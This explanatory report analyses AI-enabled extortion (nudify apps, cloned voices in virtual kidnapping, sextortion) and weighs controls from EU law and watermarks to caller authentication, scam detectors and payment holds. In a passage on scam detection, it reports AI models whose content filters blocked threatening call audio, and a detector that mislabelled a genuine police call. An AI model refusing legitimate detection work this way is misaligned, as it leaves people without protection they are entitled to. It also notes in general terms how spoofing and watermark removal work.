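Together, the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals overstate demand for fake nudes, because many of the apps also offer ordinary face swaps, dancing avatars or virtual clothes. By the group's count, after it shared its list, Apple removed 27 of the apps and left 20, while Google removed 31 and left 24.

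Some developers responded quickly. The Polish company behind a dress-up app said it had released an Android update with stronger filters and was still working on the iPhone version. The iPhone version of another app, WonderSnap, blocked a request to remove a woman's top, but the Android version carried it out. Developers can evidently add such filters when they have a reason to, and a company that sells mostly harmless features has more reason than one that sells only fake nudes.

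Even after the removals, the same group reported in April that searching the stores for "nudify" and "undress" still led to such apps, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* adds that the group believed the stores were encouraging people to download them.

### Nudify websites and the European ban

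Websites don't need an app store's approval. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harm, found 181 websites that turn pictures of real people into nudes. They had more than 40 million unique visitors a month combined. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the sites appeared to be reachable from the United Kingdom, and only two of those checked that visitors were over 18.

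San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The total had reached 22 tools by the time Mantzarlis interviewed him for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). A lawsuit can force out an operator whose name and address are known, but it is a slow way to deal with 181 websites.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. General-purpose systems also need adequate safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

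*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers sexual audio as well as pictures. The ban doesn't cover a cloned voice crying for help or a photograph of a clothed hostage with a bruised face.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban on AI nudification apps, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission immediately asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

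Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites' main safeguard was a box for users to tick to say they had consent. When his team uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, none refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

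That test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because an invented person can't give or refuse consent. A site could claim that it would have recognised and refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photographs that people have donated for the purpose, or letting regulators see in full how the sites process pictures.

The tenth site was governed by Estonian law and seemed to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A ban could plausibly work first on operators inside the EU, because national authorities can fine them, but one website on one day is weak evidence of this. The other nine may still close or block European visitors.

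### Whether people stopped using them

Visits to nudify sites had not fallen before the European ban. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Monthly traffic to one of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled. In October 2026 the ten most-visited sites had over 38 million visits, about one in six from the EU.

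That looks like nearly a fourfold increase in a year, but the two lists may contain different sites. Traffic to the top ten can also grow because other sites close and their visitors move to those still open. The figures are better evidence that traffic did not fall sharply than that it grew at any particular rate.

The closure of MrDeepfakes, a famous marketplace for sexual deepfakes, let researchers look for such movement. The site shut down in 2025 after an important service provider dropped it, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act just before. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined how much people posted on related sites afterwards. It used a synthetic control, which uses a weighted mix of unaffected activity to estimate what would have happened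 without the event.

The study concluded that the trade survived, as its title indicates. It treats the vote and the closure as one event, so it can't separate the effect of a law from the effect of losing a supplier. It also concerns people who post deepfakes for others to watch, whereas a blackmailer may make one picture and send it only to the victim.

Lakatos found in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that some nudify sites had closed but the trade as a whole had adapted. Advertising helps new sites replace old ones. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram over a few months in 2025. But ISD found that 52.4% of traffic to the top ten sites came from direct visits rather than search results or advertisements, so removing those routes would affect only some users.

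None of these figures measures blackmail. Visits could halve because curious teenagers lost interest while extortionists carried on, or stay level while extortionists moved to other tools.

### How a watermark works

Watermarks, the signals that some generators add for software to recognise, usually work like this:

1. The company that runs the generator chooses a secret pattern.
2. The generator makes tiny changes to the sound or picture so that it follows the pattern. People can't normally hear or see them.
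3. A detector that knows the pattern measures how closely a file follows it.
4. If the score is above a cutoff, the file very probably came from that generator.

A detector normally recognises only the patterns it was built for, so a family would have to try one company's detector after another. Some companies don't offer theirs to the public.

Longer recordings are easier to test, because the pattern adds up while chance similarities tend to cancel out. In a simple kind of audio watermark:

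score = strength of the watermark × √(number of sound samples)

Strength here means the size of the watermark pattern relative to the sound it is hidden in. Suppose the strength is 2%, the recording has 8,000 samples a second, as on an ordinary phone line, and the cutoff is 4. About one in 30,000 recordings without a watermark would score above that cutoff by chance. The table shows the scores when the line preserves the watermark's full strength and when it removes three-quarters of it.

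| Length of recording | Watermark intact | Watermark weakened by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 seconds | 3.1 | 0.8 |

This watermark can be detected only in the long, intact recording. Modern watermarks are more reliable because engineers train them to survive compression, but short, distorted clips are still the hardest to test. Virtual kidnappers often play such clips over the phone, with only a few sobbed words.

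### How a signed provenance record works

Provenance is recorded information about where a file came from and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the best-known standard for it. A file with a C2PA record goes through these steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a statement about the file, such as when and with what software it was made.
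2. It calculates a hash of the picture or sound and includes this in the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a secret digital key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone who later opens the file in suitable software can recalculate the hash and check the signature.
5. A program that edits the file can add a new signed statement that refers to the earlier one.

This hash, unlike the ones that platforms use to find copies of a known photograph, changes completely if the file changes at all, so it reveals any alteration made after signing.

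A valid record of origin identifies who signed a file and shows that the file hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show whether the scene was real. The student in Bangkok painted injuries on herself for her staged hostage photographs. If she had used a camera that signs its pictures, those photographs would still have had valid records, with the real camera and time.

A screenshot of a picture is a new file without the original's record of origin. Many apps also delete these records when they compress pictures. Companies can store a copy of the record online and link the picture to it with a watermark, but this works only if the watermark survives.

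### A call, a vanishing photograph and a fake nude

A label helps only if somebody checks it before acting on the fake.

| Material | Who would have to check | When | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice on a call | The phone or the phone company | While the parent is listening | May survive, but a few words are hard to test | Lost, because the call carries only sound |
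| Photograph in a timed message | The messaging app, or police with a saved copy | Before it vanishes, or afterwards | Can survive a screenshot | Lost in a screenshot, and often when the app compresses the picture |
| Fabricated nude | The platform, school or person who receives it | Before they believe it or pass it on | Present only if the tool added one | Usually missing or lost |

A parent on a kidnapping call can't check the voice for a watermark, so the phone would have to detect it and warn them. The warning might make them more willing to call the child. Watermark detection would not help if the caller used an actress, because her voice would have no watermark.

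When a photograph disappears after viewing, labels of origin are more useful to the police than to the family. If the family has taken a screenshot, investigators can ask AI companies to test it for their watermarks. A match would point to one company, whose records might identify the customer. This could save investigators from asking dozens of services in turn.

A victim of a fabricated nude would use a label to convince other people that the picture is fake. A detector result could help a teenager who is afraid that a parent won't believe them, but it wouldn't stop classmates from sharing the picture. A platform doesn't need a label to remove the picture, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real and fabricated images. The operators of nudify sites have little reason to add watermarks that could help the police.

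A missing label is weak evidence of whether a picture is genuine or fake. Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are fake, 70% of the fakes come from tools that add watermarks, and half of those watermarks survive. A perfect watermark detector would find 175 of the 500 fakes. Of the 825 pictures without a detectable watermark, 325, or 39%, would still be fake. Missing C2PA records are even weaker evidence, because most genuine photographs don't have them either.

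A label can also mislead when it is present. If someone uses an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of a hostage, the tool may accurately label the result as AI-edited, and the family could wrongly take that label as proof of a hoax.

### Who has to label AI-generated media

The European Union has the most detailed labelling rules. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI have had to mark its output in a form that software can read, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has generally had to disclose it. Goodwin notes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that these duties went ahead although the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act. According to Jarovsky, companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to mark their output. Breaking the marking rule can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

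The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the legal duties to mark and label AI-generated content. Companies that don't follow the code must still meet those duties.

The United States has no comprehensive federal labelling law. In a letter about the 2026 midterm elections, Senator Warner's office described voluntary schemes such as C2PA and a "patchwork of state laws" as some of the only meaningful measures. California and other states require some disclosure. China has required visible labels and hidden marks in files since September 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also has labelling rules.

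Extortioners will ignore a rule that requires them to label their own fakes, so the rules that help families and police are those that require AI tools to mark their output automatically. These rules work only if the extortioner uses a tool whose maker follows them.

### Whether open models defeat these controls

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. A criminal can run such a model on his own computer, where no company checks for consent, and with some skill he can switch off a watermark that the software adds. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Researchers at the security company NCC Group, quoted in Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs, found that real-time voice cloning was within reach of people with "even limited technical and financial means". On this view, controls on commercial services inconvenience honest customers without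 stopping criminals.

People who can run an AI model themselves may not bother to. The 38 million visits in one month suggest that most people who want a fake nude use a website, though nobody knows how many of those visitors were blackmailers. James Strahler, the Ohio man convicted of publishing sexual deepfakes, seems to have relied on ready-made tools. Controls can affect such tools, but he had so many to choose from that losing one would have made little difference to him.

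Nudify websites often depend on open models. Mantzarlis found that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One skilled operator can therefore make such a model available to millions of unskilled people. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the European rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that link a named person's photographs to a nudify tool. It also calls for legal duties for the companies that nudify sites need, including hosts and domain registrars. An operator can replace a model more easily than it can do without a host, and even a site as large as MrDeepfakes closed when it lost a supplier.

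How much a consent check would reduce voice cloning by criminals depends on three shares:

reduction = share who use services with the check × share the check stops × share of those who then give up cloning

If 80% of criminals who clone voices use such services, the check stops 90% of them, and half of those stopped give up, criminal cloning falls by 36%. If only one in ten gives up and the rest switch to another tool, it falls by 7%. The argument about open models is mostly about how many would switch, which traffic figures don't measure.

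Seized phones and computers would be better evidence of which tools extortioners use. If police recorded the tool that made each fake, they could see how many extortioners used commercial services, and whether that number changed after a service introduced a consent check. A voice-cloning company could help by reporting how many customers failed its check, and how many of the voices it refused to clone appeared in later complaints, cloned with another tool.

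Losing AI tools would also affect virtual kidnapping and blackmail with fake nude images differently. A gang that could no longer clone a daughter's voice could go back to using an actress or a recorded scream, so the number of kidnapping calls might hardly change. A blackmailer without a nudify tool would have to edit pictures by hand, bluff, or persuade the victim to send a real nude picture, which the victim could refuse to do.

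## Controls on calls, social platforms and payments

Whether or not extortionists use AI, they have to contact their victims and collect money. Phone companies, social platforms and banks have some control over those steps.

Readers can judge each control by which step of the scheme it interrupts, which schemes it covers, and whether anyone has measured its effect on harm, meaning the number of victims and the size of their losses. Counts of removed accounts and flagged calls measure activity, which can rise even while criminals extort just as many people.

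### Why a stranger's call can show a relative's name

In autumn 2026, a man in Wilkes County, Georgia, got a ransom call that displayed his wife's number, according to WSB-TV's *Caller spoofed wife’s number in ransom scam* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned that virtual kidnappers can spoof numbers saved in a person's contacts.

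A criminal can make a daughter's name appear on her parents' phone without access to either phone. The parents' phone looks up the incoming number in its contacts and shows the matching name, so it shows the daughter's name if the caller sends her number in place of his own. He needs to know her number and who her parents are. Teresa Murray of the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, told reporters that AI lets scammers search leaked data and public posts for family relationships.

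### How caller ID authentication works

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check whether a caller may use the number on the screen. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how it works:

1. The company that puts the call on the network grades how well it knows its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
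2. It puts the number, the grade and its own name in a digitally signed record and attaches the record to the call.
3. Other companies pass the record along with the call.
4. The company that delivers the call checks the signature, and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

The table defines each grade and gives figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software to combat robocalls (automated calls), and its figures cover calls its customers received.

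| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

An A, the top grade, makes a robocall less likely but doesn't rule one out. Because A is by far the most common grade, about 39% of the graded robocalls in these figures had it. The ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The grade also doesn't measure the caller's honesty, since an extortioner can rent a number and call from it openly. Deborah Del Mastro's caller, for example, used a local number that she didn't know.

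### Why spoofed and foreign calls still arrive

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls with internet technology, so the signed record is lost if any part of the route uses older equipment. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, told the FCC that these older links undermine the whole system. Among TransNexus's customers, 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, up from 38.0% eleven months earlier, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

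Coverage also varies by phone company. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services, found signatures on about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers but only about 20% for the others. A company that receives so many unsigned calls can't block them all, because most come from ordinary people, so a spoofed call without a signature can still get through.

Calls from abroad enter the United States through companies the FCC calls gateway providers. A 2022 FCC order requires these providers to sign internet-based calls that reach them unsigned. But they seldom know who the foreign caller is, so the signature mainly records where the call entered the country. Investigators can use it to trace the call, but a parent can't use it to check whether the number is genuine.

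The FCC acknowledges that not all companies meet their duty to sign calls. In May 2026 it proposed stricter standards for the grades, fewer exemptions and closer checks on the companies from which a provider accepts calls. It has also proposed requiring gateways to mark foreign calls and barring foreign callers from displaying US numbers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls*. That ban would prevent a caller in a Mexican prison from displaying a Californian daughter's number to fake her kidnapping, provided the gateway could tell where the call began.

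In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The measure targets robocalls and espionage. It would do little against the best-documented American virtual kidnapping calls, which came from Mexico.

Nobody has shown that STIR/SHAKEN reduces extortion. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the FCC asked in 2025 whether it should start judging the system by its effect on illegally spoofed calls, and INCOMPAS urged it to assess the real-world impact. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* states that robocall complaints have fallen significantly, to 906,622 over the five years from 2020 to 2024. But that total counts complaints, not losses, and the fall could have other causes. It is also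 a poor guide to kidnapping calls, which usually have a live caller.

### Checking whether the relative's phone is calling

Google has introduced a more direct check on calls that display a saved contact's number. It began adding the feature, called fake call detection, to Android phones in June 2026. Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, describe the steps:

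1. When a contact really calls, their phone also sends the recipient's phone an encrypted confirmation.
2. If a call arrives without the confirmation, the recipient's phone sends a query to the contact's phone.
3. If the contact's phone replies that it isn't making a call, a warning on the recipient's screen advises hanging up.

The check works equally well against a cloned voice, an actress and a recorded scream because, unlike a detector of synthetic speech, it doesn't depend on the voice. It needs no access to the conversation and is on by default.

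The feature works only if both people use Google's phone app, which limits its reach. If 40% of people had the feature, 16% of pairs of unrelated people would have it on both phones (0.4 × 0.4), and at 70% the share would be 49%. Families often buy the same kind of phone, so coverage may be higher among relatives. Google has published no error rates for the feature.

The contact's phone must also be able to reply, so the parent is unlikely to get a warning if the daughter's phone is switched off. The check doesn't apply to calls from unknown numbers like Del Mastro's. It can show that the relative's phone isn't making the call, but not that the relative is safe.

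### Software that listens for a scam

Google's Scam Detection works only on calls with numbers that aren't in the user's contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. An AI model on the phone analyses the conversation and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a message if it resembles a known scam. A scammer who spoofs a relative's saved number may therefore avoid it, and the family would have to rely on fake call detection.

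The feature is available on Pixel phones in 13 countries. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced its extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. Android Authority reported that it also does not check calls from contacts on that phone. On Pixels it is off by default, so it protects only people who turn it on before a scam call.

Google's *Use Scam Detection* states that the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it to Google. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to let the other person know the feature is on. The beep protects the privacy of honest callers, but it also alerts a kidnapper, who could then order the parent to switch the feature off.

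Google warns that Scam Detection is "not 100% accurate" but gives no error rates. It says its research and a survey of early users found that the alerts made people more cautious. A security company's evaluation ranked the Pixel 9 Pro first of four phones for protection against fraud, but Google paid for the evaluation. Google has not reported any effect on losses.

Academic tests suggest what errors to expect from such software, though none tested Google's product. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged five of 76 harmless conversations (6.6%) written to resemble scams. At that rate, someone who had five such conversations a week would get about 17 false alarms a year. The paper calls 6.6% a realistic upper bound, but with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be as high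 as 14.5%. The test also seems to have used written messages, which are easier to analyse than a frightened voice on a bad line.

A kidnapping call leaves little time for a warning, because the threat comes in the first minute. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) presents a fraud detector that can make useful predictions before a call ends. However, its developers didn't measure how soon after the fraud began it could make them, and they ran it on computers rather than phones. Their English test calls were scripts read by synthetic voices, without the interruptions and noise of real calls. They advise against blocking calls automatically, since a mistake could cut off a genuine one.

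Safety filters can also stop AI models from detecting scam calls. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), researchers gave AI models 100 Turkish calls, either as audio or as transcripts. The models did worse with audio, mainly because their content filters blocked recordings that contained swearing, intimidation or someone posing as a police officer. Such filters might also block a kidnapper's threats, so developers need to test their detectors on threatening calls.

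A detector can also mistake a genuine police call for a scam. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) gives an example of an AI model that mislabelled a lawful call from investigators this way until the researchers trained it on both honest and fraudulent conversations. For a family whose relative is really missing, a false alarm about a detective's call could do serious harm.

Monitoring calls can also reduce privacy, particularly if a company analyses them on its own servers. *ORACLE* (2026) raises this concern about continuous monitoring of what people say, and proposes looking for scams in patterns of app use instead. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes removing private details from a transcript before a model processes it, with settings that users can adjust. Removing too much could hide evidence, because private details such as a relative's name and location are also part of a kidnapper's story.

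A correct warning may not change what a person believes. In *SCRIPTMIND*'s simulated phone scam, a single warning did not significantly raise suspicion among the 30 people who received it (p ≈ 0.34). The group was too small to rule out a useful effect, but the result is a reason not to count every alert as a prevented scam.

### Defaults on social platforms

Sextortionists use social platforms to find victims, talk to them and identify their contacts. In 2024 Instagram changed its defaults to interrupt each of these steps. Teenagers' accounts now accept messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. Instagram also hides people's follower lists from accounts that show signs of sextortion, and blurs nude images sent to teenagers in private messages.

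Limits on messages stop strangers from contacting teenagers, but not an extortioner who first persuades a teenager to follow him back. They also don't cover adults, who make up most of the victims in the FBI's figures.

Hiding a target's follower list helps against both real and fabricated images, because the extortioner needs to know who would be upset to receive the picture. But Instagram hides the list only from accounts it suspects, and the extortioner may copy it before Instagram suspects his. He can also learn names in conversation before he makes any threat.

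Blurring nude images works mainly against schemes that begin with an exchange of real pictures. The phone itself detects the nudity, so the feature can work in encrypted chats, where hash matching cannot. It doesn't stop anyone from turning a holiday photograph into a fake nude, but if the extortioner sends the fake to a classmate whose phone blurs it, the classmate will see it clearly only if they choose to.

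Independent testing suggests that announced features don't always work. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and academic researchers examined 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta, which owns Instagram, said the report misrepresented its work. The tools covered many dangers besides extortion, so the result doesn't show how many of the sextortion controls fail.

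Platforms most often report how many accounts they have removed, but these totals don't measure how many people the criminals would have blackmailed from those accounts. Removing an account does more good if the platform acts before the first threat, or if it also recognises the criminal's phone and payment details when he returns.

British reports of sextortion continued to rise after Instagram changed its defaults. The defaults may still have helped, because extortionists use many platforms and reports might otherwise have risen faster. A platform could test a new default by introducing it for randomly chosen accounts first and comparing how many people in each group reported blackmail. It would also need to ask users directly, since many victims never report.

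### How extortion victims pay

Extortion payments are hard to control because they are spread over several methods. The FBI's breakdown for extortion in 2025 lists five, with shares of 28%, 28%, 27%, 11% and 6%. Blocking any one method would therefore stop at most 28% of payments, and a kidnapper who is still on the phone can tell the parent to try another. In business email compromise, by contrast, a single method accounts for 86%.

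Cryptocurrency is associated with larger losses. The table compares extortion complaints that mention it with those that don't.

| Extortion complaints in 2025 | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention cryptocurrency | 23,797 | $63.2 million | $2,656 |
| Don't mention it | 65,332 | $59.3 million | $908 |

Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 27% of the total but 52% of the losses. As with AI, though, the label means only that the complaint mentions it. Some of these victims may have been asked for bitcoin but paid nothing or paid another way.

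### Warnings and holds on transfers

Before a suspicious transfer goes through, a bank can warn the customer, ask questions, or temporarily hold the money. Since October 2024, British rules have allowed banks to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer.

A hold on a payment saves money only if the deception ends before the hold does. Del Mastro's call lasted five and a half hours, so holding her first $2,000 wire until the next morning would have given her time to reach her daughter and cancel it, but a one-hour hold would not. Students who obey a fake police officer may believe the story for weeks, so their parents could still pay after a three-day hold. Sexual blackmail may involve no deception, but a delay gives the victim time to tell someone before the money goes out.

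Google has tried a much shorter delay. If someone opens a participating bank's app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number, Android shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that the British trial helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them money. That figure doesn't measure how many of the calls were scams or how many people paid later. Few virtual kidnappers need to see the parent's screen, so the pause would seldom appear on their calls.

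Small extortion payments are also hard for banks to screen. A blackmailed teenager may send as little as $50, as Elijah Heacock did, and a bank that held every unusual payment of that size would delay a huge number of harmless ones.

The cost of holding honest payments can be set against the savings:

break-even cost per honest payment = (extortion payments stopped × average payment) / honest payments delayed

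Suppose a bank handles a million urgent transfers, of which 100 are extortion payments of $2,000 each. It holds 60 of those 100, and half of the affected customers discover the truth in time, which saves $60,000. Holding transfers is worthwhile only if delaying an honest payment costs less, on average, than the amount in the last column.

| Share of honest payments held | Honest payments delayed | Break-even cost per payment |
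|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | $1.20 |
| 2% | About 20,000 | $3 |
| 0.2% | About 2,000 | $30 |

These numbers are assumed, and the calculation leaves out savings from other frauds that the same hold would stop. It still shows that accuracy matters more than strictness. Most people lose nothing if a transfer arrives a day late, but a few need to pay a hospital deposit, a relative's bail or a deposit on a flat the same day. The bank could release such payments quickly once an employee has spoken to the customer.

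That conversation won't work if a kidnapper is listening. A clerk who asked Del Mastro aloud whether she was being scammed would have alerted the caller. A clerk could instead show the customer a printed card that asks whether someone on the phone is threatening her family, and offer to call the relative from another phone. The bank also needs a way for the police to get a ransom payment it has put on hold released in the rare case that the kidnapping is real.

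### Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks

A cryptocurrency kiosk is a machine that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency and can send it straight to a criminal. The fake public defender who called Gary Schildhorn wanted him to pay $9,000 through such machines. In 2025 the FBI received 13,460 complaints involving kiosks, with losses of $389 million, 58% more than the year before. People aged 60 and over accounted for 66% of those losses. These figures cover all crimes, and extortion's share is unknown.

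California limits cryptocurrency kiosk companies to $1,000 per customer per day. At that rate, the average loss in the FBI's kiosk complaints, about $28,900, would take 29 days to pay through one company's machines. But a customer can also use a second company's kiosk, and the limit delays smaller payments less. The average loss in extortion complaints mentioning cryptocurrency was $2,656, which a victim could pay in three days.

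A limit on cryptocurrency kiosks probably inconveniences honest customers less than a hold on urgent bank transfers, because those who want to buy more than $1,000 of cryptocurrency can use an online exchange. The limit mostly burdens people without bank accounts. Researchers could measure how much money it saves by comparing kiosk losses in states that introduce a limit with losses in states that don't, as long as they also checked whether payments by gift card and bank transfer rose.

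### How the FBI freezes a transfer

Once the money has gone, speed matters most. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank at once to recall the transfer, and to file a complaint with the full payment details, whatever the amount. Its recovery team can then start what it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain:

1. The team asks the bank that received the money to freeze it.
2. If the money has moved to another account, the team contacts that bank too.
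3. If it has gone abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

In 2025 the FBI used this process in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal (58%). Frozen money isn't necessarily returned, because several victims may have claims on the same account. A freeze can also protect people who haven't paid yet. After a fraud against a Missouri home buyer in March 2025, the FBI recognised the same receiving account in a $6 million fraud against an Oregon city government, and the bank recalled that transfer.

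The 58% rate is a poor guide to an extortion victim's chances. The average incident involved about $298,000, compared with an average loss of about $1,370 per extortion complaint. The $679 million also equals only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Of the 642 incidents with victims aged 60 or over, 528 involved technical support, account takeover, business email, property or investment fraud, so at most 114 (18%) could have been extortion. The rate for these older victims was lower, at 50%.

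The process also needs an account to freeze. If a gang member collects a wire transfer as cash in Mexico City, or the victim reads out the number on a gift card, the money may be gone within minutes. A victim who pays by bank transfer and learns the truth the same day has the best chance of recovering the money.

### The controls compared

Only the FBI's freezing process comes with a figure for money kept from criminals, and that figure covers mostly other crimes.

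| Control | Step it interrupts | Schemes it reaches | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID authentication | A call from a spoofed number | Virtual kidnapping and distress scams that use spoofing | Activity: calls signed and robocall complaints |
| Fake call detection | A call that displays a saved contact | The same, if both people use Google's phone app | No results published |
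| Scam detection during calls | The conversation | Calls from unknown numbers | Errors in laboratory tests, and users' opinions |
| Limits on strangers' messages | First contact | Sextortion of teenagers | Whether the tools work, not harm |
| Hidden follower lists | Finding people to send the picture to | Sextortion with real or fabricated images | Whether the tools work, not harm |
| Blurred nude images | Exchanging or viewing pictures | Mainly sextortion with real images | Whether the tools work, not harm |
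| Removal of accounts | Contact and threats | Mainly sextortion | Activity: accounts removed |
| 30-second pause in bank apps | Payment | Scams with screen sharing, so little extortion | Activity: calls ended |
| Holds on transfers | Payment | Virtual kidnapping and distress scams, if the hold outlasts the call | No figures for extortion |
| Limits on kiosks | Large payments in cryptocurrency | Any scheme that demands thousands of dollars this way | Losses through kiosks, but not the effect of limits |
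| FBI freezing process | Withdrawal of the money | Mainly large bank transfers | Harm, in part: 58% frozen, amount returned unknown |
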